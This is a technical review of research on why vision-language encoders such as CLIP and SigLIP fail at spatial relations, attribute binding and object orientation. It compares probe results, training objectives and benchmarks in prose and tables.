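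CLIP's matching scores are more mixed. On a benchmark that replaces one relation with another, CLIP picked the right caption 69 percent of the time. On CASP-VL, it scored the original caption above a spatially edited one only 34 percent of the time. Text-only models score at chance on the first benchmark, so CLIP probably did not reach 69 percent by rejecting captions that sound unnatural. But that benchmark also replaces non-spatial relations, which may be easier to match to an image.

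### Binding within each modality but not across them

Similarly, probes can read attribute binding from CLIP's vectors, but the matching score barely reflects it. Koishigarina and colleagues compared the weights of their image probes and caption probes and found cosines of only 0.09 to 0.20, which means the two encoders store the same fact along mostly different directions.

Their linear transformation of the caption vectors is a single matrix trained with swapped captions as wrong answers. It raised the cosines to between 0.65 and 0.78 and the matching accuracy on unseen pairings to at least 0.94. This is good evidence of an access failure, because a linear map can't add information that the vectors lack. The matrix also raised CLIP's score on ARO's relation captions from 0.63 to 0.82. This gain is harder to interpret, because many rearranged captions are implausible and training on rearranged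 captions can teach a model to avoid them.

With the transformation trained on attributes, the model only matched CLIP on a spatial benchmark, but it improved when the training included spatial data. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) argues that no linear map can fully align typical vision and language representations, because they disagree about which things are similar. In one example, two captions have a cosine similarity of 0.97, while their images have a cosine similarity of −0.06. A linear map can still fix one kind of swap, but this argument makes it unlikely that a single matrix could fix every kind of error.

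*How can embedding models bind concepts?* (Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh, 2026) explains how CLIP can bind attributes within one modality. The vector for a two-object scene is roughly the sum of one vector per object, with different vectors for "red cube" and "blue cube". Subtracting one object's vector and adding another's gives a vector that behaves like the one for a scene with the first object replaced by the second. Probes can therefore find "red cube" directly.

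The vectors for objects follow no simple rule. Uselis and colleagues trained small networks to predict CLIP's scene vectors from lists of colours and shapes. For combinations outside the training data, the predicted image vectors usually contained the right colours and shapes, but contained the right objects in fewer than 20 percent of cases. If CLIP's image and text encoders have each in effect memorised their own code for every combination, there is little reason to expect the two codes to match for combinations that captions rarely mention. This could plausibly explain the mismatch, though the test depends on which networks make the predictions.

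### Can a single space hold all of it?

Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Is CLIP ideal?*, argue that better training can't solve the problem. On their account, no space in which images and captions are unit vectors compared by cosine can represent which objects are present and also represent attribute binding, spatial relations or negation. (The abstract makes the stronger claim that no space can combine any two of the four, but the proofs only set the first against each of the others.)

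The proof for binding has three steps. First, the vector for an image of two objects should be close to both objects' vectors and far from all others, and the normalised sum of the two objects' vectors does this best. Second, a red car's vector must stay closer to those of other cars than to those of other objects, so "red" can shift it only slightly, and the shift should be towards the caption "red". Third, adding the vectors for "red car" and "black ball" gives car + ball + red + black, which is also the sum for "black car" and "red ball", so the two scenes get the same vector.

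The argument depends on its second step, which assumes that "red" shifts every object's vector in the same direction. A bag of words does exactly this, so the proof comes close to assuming its conclusion. Kang and colleagues add random noise to the shift and find that the cosine between the two scenes is still about 1, but their condition for binding requires only that it be below 1.

A small construction avoids the contradiction. Give every object, every attribute and every combination its own direction, all at right angles, and let

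$$\text{red cube} = e_{\text{cube}} + \tfrac12 e_{\text{red}} + \tfrac12 e_{\text{red cube}}.$$

Build captions and images by the same rule, add up the objects in a scene and scale the sum to length 1. An image of a red cube and a blue ball then has these cosines with three captions:

| Caption | Cosine |
|---|---|
| red cube and blue ball | 1.00 |
| blue cube and red ball | 0.83 |
| red cube and blue cone | 0.58 |

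The swapped caption is closer to the image than a caption with a wrong object, as Kang and colleagues require, and the correct caption is still the closest. Ten objects and ten attributes need 120 dimensions, and CLIP has at least 512. Larger vocabularies would need directions that are only nearly at right angles, or a more compact code such as the one in Lo's theorem.

The proof for spatial relations has a similar weakness. It uses three images and three captions with vectors *t*₁, *t*₂ and *t*₃. The first two captions describe locations and the third a relation. Image 1 matches all three captions, image 2 only the locations and image 3 only the relation, so image 1 should resemble both of the others. Kang and colleagues place each image as close as possible to its correct captions and as far as possible from the wrong ones. The parts of the image vectors that encode the arrangement are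 then proportional to

$$t_1+t_2+t_3, \qquad t_1+t_2-t_3, \qquad -t_1-t_2+t_3.$$

If the captions are at right angles, the first part has a dot product of 1 with the second and −1 with the third, so image 1 can't resemble both. But an image doesn't have to point away from a wrong caption. If wrong captions contribute nothing, the three parts become *t*₁ + *t*₂ + *t*₃, *t*₁ + *t*₂ and *t*₃. The dot products are then 2 and 1, which removes the contradiction.

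Uselis and colleagues found evidence that encoders compared by a dot product can still learn binding. They trained pairs of encoders from scratch with a contrastive loss on synthetic two-object scenes, then tested them on objects whose combinations of properties had never appeared in training. With 125,000 possible objects, accuracy on swapped properties rose from below chance to nearly perfect when the training data included 40 percent of the objects instead of 30 percent. In the models that generalised, each object's vector was close to a product of its properties' vectors, a simple rule that both encoders can share and that adding the vectors can't reproduce. The scenes were artificial, and the experiment didn't test spatial relations.

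The surviving part of the impossibility argument describes encoders that add up attributes and objects independently, and CLIP's score resembles that of such an encoder. Kang and colleagues' practical proposal doesn't depend on the proofs. They compare every caption token with every image patch and train a small network to score the grid of similarities. This raised accuracy on What's Up from about 31 to 64 percent, but the method needs all the patches and tokens at search time.

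### Absent, lost in pooling or out of reach

| Information | Before pooling | Pooled vector | Matching score | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right, clean photographs | present | explicit | chance | out of reach |
| Left or right, composites and clutter | present | no shared direction | near chance | lost in pooling |
| Which object has which attribute | present | explicit | near chance | out of reach |
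| Relation word in a caption | present | mostly lost | mixed | lost in pooling |
| What is on what in a caption | unknown | faint trace | slightly above chance | undecided |

None of these experiments found that left and right are absent from a contrastive encoder's patch features. The information most likely to be absent is the order of the objects in a caption. The sentence vector lacks it, but the individual tokens might still contain it. Whether the encoder represents front and behind remains an open question, because neither mirroring an image nor rotating it by a quarter turn swaps them.

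Contrastive training gives only a weak incentive to encode left and right. As with attribute binding, this shows in the matching score, but the pooled image vector can still contain the information. Training does not make the image and text encoders store it along the same direction. Adding relations to the captions may not be enough to fix this, since Mostajabdaveh and Zhou trained models from scratch on such captions and the models' scores for left and right stayed at chance.

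## Is orientation missing from vision models, or present and unread?

According to an older hypothesis, vision-language models misjudge orientation because their vision encoders discard it. Encoders such as CLIP and SigLIP learn to match images with captions, and captions rarely mention which way up an object is. If the encoder's output contained nothing about orientation, no language model could recover it. Gopinath, Krishnaswamy and Draper (2026), in *Why MLLMs Struggle to Determine Object Orientations*, trace this hypothesis to Tong and colleagues (2024) and Nichols and colleagues (2025). (An MLLM, or multimodal large language model, means a vision-language model here.) Very poor test scores prompted the hypothesis. Nichols and colleagues asked 15 models detailed questions about objects' orientation, and the best answered 34 percent correctly.

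Newer models do better, at least on coarse questions. In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked models which way an object faces from the camera's perspective: front, back, left, right, up or down. They used 240 photorealistic images and 240 simple drawings in which coloured markers show the object's front. Each model answered first without examples and then with 16 solved examples in the prompt. Random guessing would get 16.7 percent of the answers right.

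| Accuracy (%) | Photorealistic, no examples | Photorealistic, 16 examples | Drawings, no examples | Drawings, 16 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 77.5 | 84.2 | 78.2 | 99.7 |
| Gemma-4 31B | 77.5 | 87.8 | 79.2 | 100.0 |
| InternVL3.5 38B | 70.0 | 73.2 | 50.0 | 89.2 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 28.3 | 72.8 | 15.0 | 99.9 |

The examples don't change the model's weights, and the encoder processes each image separately, so it computes the same features for the test image with or without the examples. The gains must come from how the language model uses those features. Some of the improvement on the drawings may come from learning what the markers mean, but Qwen3.5 could not have gone from below-chance accuracy to 99.9 percent if its encoder had discarded the direction.

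### Reading an angle from the patch grid

Gopinath and colleagues tested the older hypothesis on a harder task, estimating an angle. They rotated pictures in steps of one degree and gave them to four models. LLaVA-OneVision, which uses SigLIP, and Qwen2.5-VL, which has its own encoder, received both the original picture and the rotated one. LLaVA-1.5 and 1.6, which use CLIP, received a single picture of a rotated disc on a fixed background, with a dog, a lizard or a train shown on the disc.

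The models' answers were nearly useless. LLaVA-OneVision answered "90 degrees" for 149 of 180 rotations of a dog photograph, and Qwen2.5-VL did so for 142. LLaVA-1.5 gave 58 usable answers about the dog on the disc, and 16 were within 45 degrees of the correct angle, compared with about 15 expected from random guessing.

Linear probes did far better on the same encoders' features. Gopinath and colleagues concatenated all of an image's patch features into a single vector of 500,000 to 3.4 million numbers. They fitted ridge regressions to predict the sine and cosine of the angle on 80 percent of one picture's rotations and tested them on the other 20 percent. When the whole picture turned, the mean error was 0.4 to 2.3 degrees for SigLIP and 1.3 to 2.9 degrees for Qwen's encoder. For the discs and CLIP, it was 0.4 to 2.1 degrees.

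These results rule out the strongest form of the older hypothesis for these encoders, because their patch features clearly do change with rotation. They are much weaker evidence that the encoders represent orientation as a concept, since even raw pixels should pass this test. A ridge probe's weights are a weighted sum of its training images, so its prediction depends on a new image only through that image's dot products with them. When a disc turns in front of a fixed background, the dot product of two versions, as lists of pixels, depends only on the angle between them. Call it *k*(θ − φ). If we weight every rotation φ by its cosine and add up the dot products, we get

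$$\int k(\theta-\varphi)\cos\varphi\,d\varphi = \cos\theta\int k(u)\cos u\,du.$$

The integral on the right is a constant, so the sum is proportional to cos θ if that constant isn't zero. It is positive whenever similarity falls steadily as the angle between two versions grows. The same method gives sin θ. Gopinath and colleagues report no baseline from raw pixels or from an encoder with random weights, so it is unclear how much the trained encoders contribute.

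Oddly, the error did not grow as the disc shrank, which suggests the same conclusion. LLaVA-1.5's mean error was 1.41 degrees for the largest disc and 0.67 degrees for the smallest. At the smallest size, the dog was 18 pixels across in a picture 500 pixels wide, about one cell of CLIP's 24-by-24 grid. An encoder that had to recognise a dog to judge its tilt would presumably do worse on the small one.

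This oddity led Gopinath and colleagues to rotate the background as well. Probes fitted with a fixed background then had mean errors of 60 to 97 degrees, while random guessing would give 90. When the training images included rotated backgrounds and rotated discs, the probes' errors on a new background pattern were about 1 to 4 degrees. However, the disc still showed the same picture of an animal or train, and none of the tests used a new object.

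### Why the traffic scenes gave a different result

Theodoridis and colleagues could barely decode a pedestrian's walking direction from averaged encoder features, while the other experiment had orientation errors below 3 degrees. These results may not conflict, because the two experiments have little in common beyond the word "orientation".

| | Rotation regression | Traffic scenes |
|---|---|---|
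| Concept | angle in the picture plane | heading left or right |
| What the probe reads | all patch features, joined | their average |
| Test images | other rotations of the same picture | scenes in a new town |

If patch features encode only what each patch contains, averaging them loses which way a dog faces, just as it loses the order of the dog and the sofa, because head-then-tail and tail-then-head have the same average. A probe on the concatenated patch features can recover the direction just from whether the head is in the first patch.

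The same probe fails when the dog moves, because its weights are tied to fixed positions. Detecting a head in the first patch doesn't help when the dog is in the seventh and eighth. Gopinath and colleagues didn't encounter this problem with their probes because the object stayed in the same position.

Tilt and heading are also different concepts, and tilt may survive averaging over patches better. Tilting a picture turns upright edges into slanted ones, and an average could reflect the slant wherever the edges are. A pedestrian walking left is roughly the mirror image of one walking right, and most of the outline looks alike in both. However, Sonthalia and colleagues found that pooled embeddings sort photographs of heads poorly by roll, which is a tilt.

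By the definitions used here, rotation is at least implicit in the patch features of these encoders, and a pedestrian's heading is not reliably explicit in the average of those features. The two results are compatible, but neither experiment settles whether the patch features hold orientation in a form that carries over from one object to another.

An experiment could settle whether orientation is missing or present and unread. Researchers would render several hundred objects with a clear front and top, such as cars, dogs and chairs, at random positions in front of varied backgrounds, and vary heading and tilt separately. They would fit probes on some objects and test them on others. The probes would use the average over the whole image, the average over the object's own patches, or the full grid of patches. Researchers would also run the same probes on raw pixels and on an encoder with random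 weights.

If a probe on the average of the object's patches predicts orientation for new objects, orientation is explicit there, and averaging in the rest of the image obscured it. If only a probe on the full grid works, orientation is implicit in the arrangement of the patches. That probe would need to locate the object first, so a linear one might not be enough. If every probe does no better on new objects than the same probe on raw pixels, the encoder adds nothing general about orientation, and the older hypothesis was roughly right. A second stage could test whether the language model uses the object's patch features by transplanting them from a left-facing image into the processing of a right-facing one and checking whether the model's answer changes.

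### Models that do worse than their own features

Orientation is one case of a wider pattern. *Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) compared vision-language models with direct readings of their encoders on six visual tasks. The models combined a frozen encoder with the language model Vicuna, so both tests used the same encoder features.

In the three matching tasks, one image has a marked point and a second has four candidate points. The direct reading compares the patch feature at each candidate with the one at the marked point and picks the most similar. Picking the odd object out and matching art styles also need only similarity scores. The depth task is to judge which of two objects is closer, and for this Fu, Bonnen and colleagues trained a separate network on the patch features.

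| Accuracy (%) | DINOv2, direct | DINOv2, model's answer | CLIP, direct | CLIP, model's answer | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same part of a similar object | 53.6 | 22.5 | 38.4 | 29.7 | 25 |
| Same point in a changed view | 81.9 | 17.0 | 53.2 | 18.1 | 25 |
| Part with the same function | 41.1 | 15.5 | 29.5 | 17.1 | 25 |
| Closer object | 88.7 | 65.3 | 85.2 | 62.3 | 50 |
| Matching art style | 67.5 | 53.0 | 76.1 | 53.8 | 50 |
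| Odd object out | 59.8 | 31.5 | 50.3 | 32.8 | 25–33 |

The information remains available through most of the language model. On the four tasks where the direct reading was repeated layer by layer, it worked about as well in most language layers as in the encoder, with some sharp drops at the last layer. Adding up to ten trainable vectors to the prompt helped little. On most tasks, fine-tuning the language model helped more than fine-tuning the encoder or the projector that connects it to the language model.

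The comparison favours the direct reading, though, because the researchers gave their program the locations of the points and wrote it to compare them. The model has to infer from a text prompt that "B" refers to a dot in the second image, find that dot and compare it with another. The gap in accuracy therefore reflects both lost visual information and the difficulty of following the instruction, and we can't tell from it how much each contributes.

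DINOv2, which was trained without captions, gave the best results on five of the six tasks when its features were read directly, but the vision-language model built on it was never the best. Comparing encoders' training objectives by the answers of vision-language models will therefore underrate what training without captions makes available.

*Why are Visually-Grounded Language Models Bad at Image Classification?* (Zhang, Unell and colleagues, 2024) used linear probes and found a similar gap in a task as basic as naming an object. It tested LLaVA-1.5-7B on ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

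| What gives the answer | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Model's written answer | 22.8 |
| Most probable class name, according to the model | 35.3 |
| The same, corrected for how likely each name is without the image | 47.6 |
| CLIP's own image-text score | 74.8 |
| Linear probe on the model's last layer | 77.1 |
| Linear probe on CLIP | 85.2 |

The first row exaggerates the problem because it counts "small rodent" as wrong for a guinea pig, just as it does "rabbit". Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, show that such scoring choices have led studies of this question to conflicting conclusions. The probe also had an advantage, since it learned from labelled ImageNet photographs and the model did not. But in the third row, where the model chooses from the same 1,000 names as the probe, a gap of nearly 30 points remains.

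### Diffuse coding, strong priors or too little training

Gopinath and colleagues suggest that language models may fail to use orientation because the encoder spreads the information across too many feature values. They took the features of a rotated image and gradually replaced their values with those from the same image at 9 degrees, until the probe's prediction moved to 9 degrees. This took at least 16,000 to 20,000 values for CLIP, 128,000 for Qwen's encoder and 540,000 for SigLIP, even when they started with the values that had the largest probe weights.

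This is weak evidence about the encoder, because ridge regression itself spreads weight over every value that helps. It penalizes large weights, so it favors small weights on a thousand correlated values over a large weight on one. A probe limited to a few values might do nearly as well. It is also unclear why spread alone would be an obstacle, since each layer of a language model already computes weighted sums over thousands of values. Spread across patches could matter more, because the language model would have to combine the patches through attention. One CLIP patch has 1,024 values, so 20,000 values come from at least 20 patches.

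There is better evidence for language priors, which are expectations learned in training that favour one answer whatever the image shows. Fu, Bonnen and colleagues replaced the images with blanks and found that the models chose A, B, C and D in nearly the same proportions as before. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) reports that many models give the same answer about an optical illusion even after an edit to the image reverses the correct answer.

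Wang and colleagues measured models' prior expectations about which way objects face. In 160 of their photorealistic images, the object faces front, back, left or right. In the other 80, an image generator had turned it to face up or down. Without examples, Qwen3-VL 32B scored 93.3 percent on the ordinary directions and 45.9 percent on up and down. When the researchers replaced each image with a short description such as "A girl carrying an umbrella", the model still scored 42.1 percent on the ordinary directions, well above guessing, but only 2.7 percent on up and down.

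Sixteen examples raised accuracy on unusual directions by 21 points in the 32-billion-parameter model and by 39.8 points in the 235-billion-parameter one, but hardly changed accuracy on ordinary directions. Blocking the language model's access to the image tokens that most strongly suggest the object's name raised the 32-billion-parameter model's overall accuracy on direction from 73.2 to 79.3 percent. Blocking the same number of random tokens instead lowered it to 70.0 percent.

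The model may expect umbrellas to be upright, or it may rarely answer "up" about any object. The images can't distinguish these two priors because every object facing up or down is in the edited set. If the model rarely answers "up", the examples could help by showing that "up" and "down" do occur. As evidence against this, the 8-billion-parameter model saw the same kind of examples and got 11.5 points worse on the unusual directions.

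A prior also can't explain every failure. If the prior only overrode good visual information at the last step, a probe on the last token should still find the right answer. In the traffic scenes, the probe often found it for bicycles, but for pedestrians it found little or no sign of it. The language model seems never to have computed the pedestrians' direction from the patches.

That failure fits better with a shortage of training examples that name direction. Zhang, Unell and colleagues counted how often each ImageNet class appears in LLaVA's public training data. LLaVA-1.5-7B recognised 82.7 percent of images from classes with more than 10,000 mentions and 3.0 percent from classes with fewer than 10. When CLIP, LLaVA's image encoder, classified images by its own image-text score, accuracy did not depend on these counts, so the encoder distinguished rare classes as well as common ones.

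Fine-tuning on ImageNet removed the dependence on the counts. Training the projector alone gave 85.7 percent accuracy, about the same as a linear probe on CLIP. On three other datasets, captions that mentioned the class worked nearly as well as bare labels, with accuracies of 85 to 96 percent compared with 90 to 98. The model had lacked practice in connecting visual features to their names.

Direction is probably harder to repair by fine-tuning the projector. LLaVA's projector transforms each patch feature separately, so it can translate a concept that is explicit in a patch, as object identity seems to be, but it can't combine patches. If direction is implicit in how the patches are arranged, the language model must also learn to combine them. This may be why fine-tuning the projector was enough for object names, while Fu, Bonnen and colleagues got larger gains from fine-tuning the language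 model on tasks that compare locations.

The training signal for direction may be unreliable as well as rare. Jung and colleagues, whose benchmark supplied the ordinary directions in Wang and colleagues' test, blame poor orientation scores on inconsistent annotation. If so, more data of the same kind may not help much. Gopinath and colleagues cite a study in which adding training data did not improve every spatial task.

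The training-signal account has strong evidence for object names and indirect evidence for direction, but it explains more than the alternatives do. A model that has rarely had to connect visual features to "left" or "90 degrees" has learned little that could override its expectations, so a strong prior would be partly a consequence of weak training. One could check this by counting direction words in LLaVA's training data, separately for each kind of object. If the account is right, the model should judge direction best for the objects whose direction is mentioned most often and most consistently in the data, and a probe on the encoder should show no such pattern.

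## Do captioning objectives or richer captions make relations explicit?

A captioner's loss rises when it fails to predict which side a caption names, so captioning ought to teach relations better than contrastive training. In *Image Captioners Are Scalable Vision Learners Too*, Tschannen, Kumar and colleagues (2023) trained a captioning model and a CLIP-style model, each with just under 200 million parameters, on the same billion web images with English captions and with nearly the same computing time. Besides their objectives, the models differ in how they use image features. The contrastive model averages its patch features into one vector, while the captioner's decoder attends to the patch features directly.

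### A captioner without the image

Tschannen and colleagues tested both models on ARO, the benchmark that pairs each caption with a rearranged copy. The captioner's answer is the caption it gives the higher probability. As a control, they trained a third model on the captions alone.

| Accuracy on ARO (%) | Relations | Attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50 | 50 |
| Contrastive model | 39.7 | 53.2 |
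| Captioner | 86.6 | 88.9 |
| Captioner without images | 86.2 | 83.7 |

The blind captioner does almost as well on relations as the one that sees the picture, because many of the rearranged captions are implausible whatever the picture shows. Few photographs contain grass on a cow. The captioner's score for a caption *t* and an image *x* splits into two parts:

$$\log p(t\mid x) = \log p(t) + \log\frac{p(t\mid x)}{p(t)}.$$

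The blind captioner estimates log *p*(*t*), the plausibility of the text, and the rest of the captioner's score is what the image adds. An ideally trained contrastive score contains only what the image adds, plus a constant for each image. The wrong captions in a batch come from the same collection as the right one, so knowing that a caption is common doesn't help to pick it out. Text plausibility therefore raises the captioner's score on ARO, but the contrastive objective never trains it, so the 47-point gap between the two models is very weak evidence about vision.

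Giving the captioner the image raised its accuracy over the blind captioner's by 0.4 points for relations and 5.2 for attributes. Those gains equal about 3 percent of the blind captioner's errors on relations and a third of its errors on attributes. The small gain for relations doesn't prove that the captioner can't detect them, because the blind captioner errs when the true caption is less plausible, and in those cases the image has to outweigh the text. Subtracting the blind captioner's score from the ordinary captioner's would isolate the image's contribution and allow a fairer comparison.

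SugarCrepe, a later benchmark, has more plausible wrong captions, which replace a word, swap two words or add a detail. Tschannen and colleagues note that a model given the captions without the image does no better than chance on this benchmark.

| Accuracy on SugarCrepe (%) | Replace | Swap | Add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive model | 82.0 | 63.2 | 81.9 |
| Captioner | 88.2 | 84.0 | 98.9 |

The result for added details may partly reflect caption length, because every extra word lowers a caption's total log-probability. Swapped captions have the same words as the originals, so the captioner's 21-point lead on them is much better evidence that it tracks which object is which. But the swaps exchange objects or attributes in many kinds of captions and don't isolate spatial relations. The score also comes from a decoder that can attend to every patch, so it would be just as high if the relation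 were only implicit in the patch features.

### Probes of captioners' features are scarce

Tschannen and colleagues fitted linear probes to the average of the captioner's patch features only to classify objects. On ImageNet, the captioner did slightly worse than the contrastive model, but the gap almost vanished when the probe could learn attention weights for pooling the patches. They suggest that contrastive training makes concepts linearly separable in the average because its loss uses that average, while a decoder that attends to the patches doesn't need them to be. This fits the prediction that a captioner may do better on a concept without making it explicit in the averaged features. Nobody in these comparisons tested that prediction for relations by fitting a linear probe for them to the averaged features.

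The closest substitute is a set of experiments in which they froze each encoder and trained the same kind of new decoder on its features. On GQA, whose questions about photographs often concern relations, the captioner's encoder scored 55.0 percent and the contrastive one 54.8. The captioner's encoder had a clear advantage on questions that require reading text in the image, where it led by 62.2 to 56.5. These results suggest that much of the captioner's lead on swapped captions comes from its decoder, although GQA mixes many kinds of question, so its total score could hide a gain on relations.

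In ordinary captioning, later words become easier to guess from earlier ones, which weakens the training signal that reaches the image encoder. To strengthen that signal, Tschannen and colleagues trained a variant of the captioner that predicted all the words at once, from the image alone, in three quarters of its training examples. This improved object classification, but accuracy stayed about the same on ARO's relations (86.7 percent) and SugarCrepe's swaps (83.1 percent).

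### Global and local versions of the two losses

Comparisons of released models are harder to interpret because the models differ in their data as well as their losses. Al-Tahan, Garrido and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Does Not Improve Relational Understanding*, concluded that a suitable objective helps with relations but scale does not. One of the strongest models in their comparison was NegCLIP, a version of CLIP that Yuksekgonul and colleagues fine-tuned with rearranged captions as extra wrong answers. BLIP, which combines contrastive, captioning and matching losses, did better than NegCLIP on attributes and on SugarCrepe but worse on ARO's relation test, which is a poor way to rank objectives given the blind captioner's score.

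In *Does Vision-Language Pretraining Granularity Matter?* (2026), Musinguzi, Katumba and Mitra controlled the comparison much better. They trained the same vision encoder from scratch on 100,000 chest X-ray studies, once with each of nine objectives, then froze it and trained a new head for each task. The global objectives use a whole image and its report, while the local ones use a region of the chest and the phrase that describes it.

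| Task and score | Global captioning | Global contrastive | Local captioning | Local contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions (overlap with the reference answer) | 24.0 | 20.9 | 26.4 | 28.6 |
| Locating abnormalities (average precision) | 3.8 | 2.7 | 5.6 | 6.6 |
| Classifying disease (linear probe, AUROC × 100) | 64.5 | 65.3 | below 63.5 | 63.5 |

Captioning does better than contrastive training on the first two tasks when the losses are global, but worse when they are local. The local contrastive loss compares a phrase with the patch features inside its region, so the model doesn't have to describe the whole image with one vector. This suggests that ordinary contrastive training is weak partly because of what it compares, not because it uses wrong answers as such. With a linear probe, the global contrastive model again does better than the global captioner, as it did on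 ImageNet.

The local objectives also learned from boxes drawn around the regions, an advantage the global objectives lacked. Among the global losses, a contrastive loss that judges each image-text pair separately scored 5.0 on locating abnormalities, higher than both global objectives in the table, so the choice between captioning and contrast was not the largest factor even there. Musinguzi and colleagues report no separate score for relations.

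### A relation in every caption

If the problem is that captions rarely mention relations, one could change the captions and keep the contrastive loss. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou tested this at moderate scale by training 24 CLIP models from scratch on 373,528 annotated photographs, varying the share of captions that stated a true relation up to 100 percent. Each model then had to pick which of two What's Up photographs matched a caption containing "left" or "right". Average accuracy was 0.500, which is chance level, and showed no upward trend as the share rose. Training on captions that stated the wrong relation half the time gave indistinguishable results, which strongly suggests that the models did not use the relation.

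They attribute the failure to the text encoder. Even with a relation in every caption, the vectors for "left" and "right" captions had a cosine similarity of 0.987, and they argue that a contrastive loss never requires the encoder to separate two words that appear in nearly identical contexts. As with the released encoders, this closeness alone isn't enough to explain the failure. For the model to tell the captions apart, the difference between their vectors has to point in a useful direction, and apparently it didn't.

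Mirror twins should provide that direction. When Mostajabdaveh and Zhou put each photograph's mirror image and reversed caption into the same batch, accuracy was 0.47 to 0.53 over three runs, compared with 0.40 to 0.49 without the twins. This counts against the prediction that twins improve the score, at least at this scale. The training loss on the twins would help explain why. If it stayed near log 2, the models never learned to separate them. If it fell well below that, the models learned to separate the training twins in a way that didn't transfer to What's Up.

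Two studies using synthetic data had better results. Hoehing, Rushe and Ventresque (2023), in *What's left can't be right*, pasted pairs of generated objects onto backgrounds, once in each order, and fine-tuned CLIP with both versions in the same batch. Each batch had 512 examples, 64 from these pairs and the rest from COCO. Accuracy on left/right captions for real photographs rose from 0.49 to 0.56–0.57.

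The cosine between opposite captions in the text encoder fell from 0.99 to 0.59. Part of this drop came from embeddings spreading out in general, since the cosine between random nouns also fell, from 0.79 to 0.17. But the distance between opposite captions rose from 22 to 70 percent of the distance between random nouns. This large separation came with a gain of only 7 or 8 points, which is further evidence that the distance between captions is not the main obstacle. Some test captions, such as "the wall is to the right of the elephant", are ambiguous even to people, which limits the possible gain.

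In *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models*, Yamamoto, Noguchi and Tanizawa (2026) trained small contrastive models from scratch on images that were rows of ten pixels, each with one or two numbered objects. A caption might state that object 17 is on the left of object 19. The models learned the relation and applied it to objects that had appeared only alone in training. A version with 4-by-4 images reached 98 percent accuracy. Training on more kinds of object helped much more than training on more positions.

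| Training | Twins in a batch | Test | Left/right accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, from scratch | none | one caption, two photographs | 0.50 |
| Photographs, from scratch | every image | one caption, two photographs | 0.47–0.53 |
| Pasted objects and COCO, fine-tuning | 32 pairs in 512 examples | one photograph, two captions | 0.56–0.57 |
| Numbered pixels, from scratch | by chance, about one image in five | one image, all captions | up to 0.98 |

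The last estimate, of how often twins share a batch, follows from the design of the training set. One typical set has 2,100 two-object images, ten for each ordered pair of 15 objects, and 100 single-object images. With batches of 50, an image of 17 to the left of 19 has about a one-in-five chance of sharing its batch with an image of 19 to the left of 17. Training therefore gave the toy models a strong incentive to tell the two orders apart, which CLIP's training lacks.

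Their visual task was also easier than it would be with photographs, where an encoder has to find the objects among many patches before it can compare their positions. Yamamoto and colleagues found attention heads in the image encoder that mostly attend to whichever object is further right, regardless of its identity. Removing the interaction between position and content that produces this pattern cut accuracy to about 0.5, although the model could still recognise which objects were present.

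The fine-tuning results are harder to reconcile. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou also fine-tuned a pretrained CLIP on synthetic images with swapped versions in the batch, but it stayed at chance on What's Up. They see no contradiction with Hoehing and colleagues' results, since the data and tests differ. Hoehing and colleagues took the nouns for their training images from the benchmark they tested on, so their model was trained and tested on the same kinds of object. Scoring their model on What's Up would show how much of the difference comes from the test.

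### Hard negatives and noun phrases

Hard negatives are wrong answers chosen to resemble the right one. NegCLIP trains CLIP with rearranged captions as hard negatives, which raised its accuracy on ARO's relation test from 59 to 81 percent. But Hoehing and colleagues found that NegCLIP scores 50 percent on the test's left/right questions, where both orders are about equally common, so plausibility doesn't help. Much of NegCLIP's improvement on ARO could therefore come from learning which captions sound wrong.

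SugarCrepe++ makes this shortcut harder to use by giving two correct captions in different words, both of which must score higher than the wrong one. *No Hard Negatives Required* compares several models on the swapped captions of both benchmarks. It also compares them on ImageNet, which shows how much accuracy they lost there from the extra training.

| Accuracy (%) | SugarCrepe swaps | SugarCrepe++ swaps | ImageNet |
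|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50 | 33 | 0.1 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 62.7 | 45.7 | 63.3 |
| NegCLIP | 75.3 | 53.4 | 55.7 |
| CE-CLIP (hard negatives) | 74.9 | 34.3 | 40.4 |
| DAC-LLM (dense captions and hard negatives) | 74.6 | 32.2 | 51.1 |
| SigLIP, fine-tuned on detailed captions | 69.7 | 49.8 | 75.9 |
| C²LIP (noun phrases) | 73.1 | 55.2 | 73.5 |

CE-CLIP and DAC-LLM match NegCLIP on the older benchmark but perform at chance on the newer one. They seem to have learned to reject a particular style of wrong caption. NegCLIP keeps part of its gain on the newer benchmark.

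Richer captions alone did little. Fine-tuning SigLIP on detailed captions with its usual loss raised its accuracy on SugarCrepe++ swaps only from 48.0 to 49.8. *Long Story Short* (2025) likewise finds that DAC and DCI, two models trained on dense captions, score below the original CLIP on SugarCrepe++ and Winoground, a small benchmark of captions with the same words in different orders.

*No Hard Negatives Required* proposes C²LIP, a method that uses shorter pieces of text because a bag of words is often enough to match a long caption to its image. C²LIP extracts noun phrases such as "a red couch" from each caption and trains the image vector to match each phrase separately. A second loss uses each phrase to pool the patches that resemble it, so the training signal reaches the patch features before they are combined. Accuracy on replaced relations was 78.9 percent, compared with 73.5 percent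 for SigLIP fine-tuned on the same captions. The phrase-matching loss alone achieved 78.5 percent.

Noun phrases leave out the words that relate one object to another, so the gain on relations is indirect. Many of the benchmark's replaced relations also aren't spatial. The method seems to mostly improve the pooled vector. C²LIP beat the original SigLIP by 6.8 points on SugarCrepe overall when image-text similarity determined the answer, but by only 0.4 points when both encoders passed their patch features to a language model.

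### The text encoder as a bottleneck

An image encoder can't match a relation that is missing from the caption's vector. Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023), in *Text encoders bottleneck compositionality in contrastive vision-language models*, trained a language model to reconstruct captions from that single vector, then tested it on 18,100 short prompts. A reconstruction counted as correct only if every word was right.

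| Exact reconstructions (%) | "a cat and a dog" | "a cat to the left of a dog" | All prompts except counts and negations |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 13.4 | 6.2 | 13.2 |
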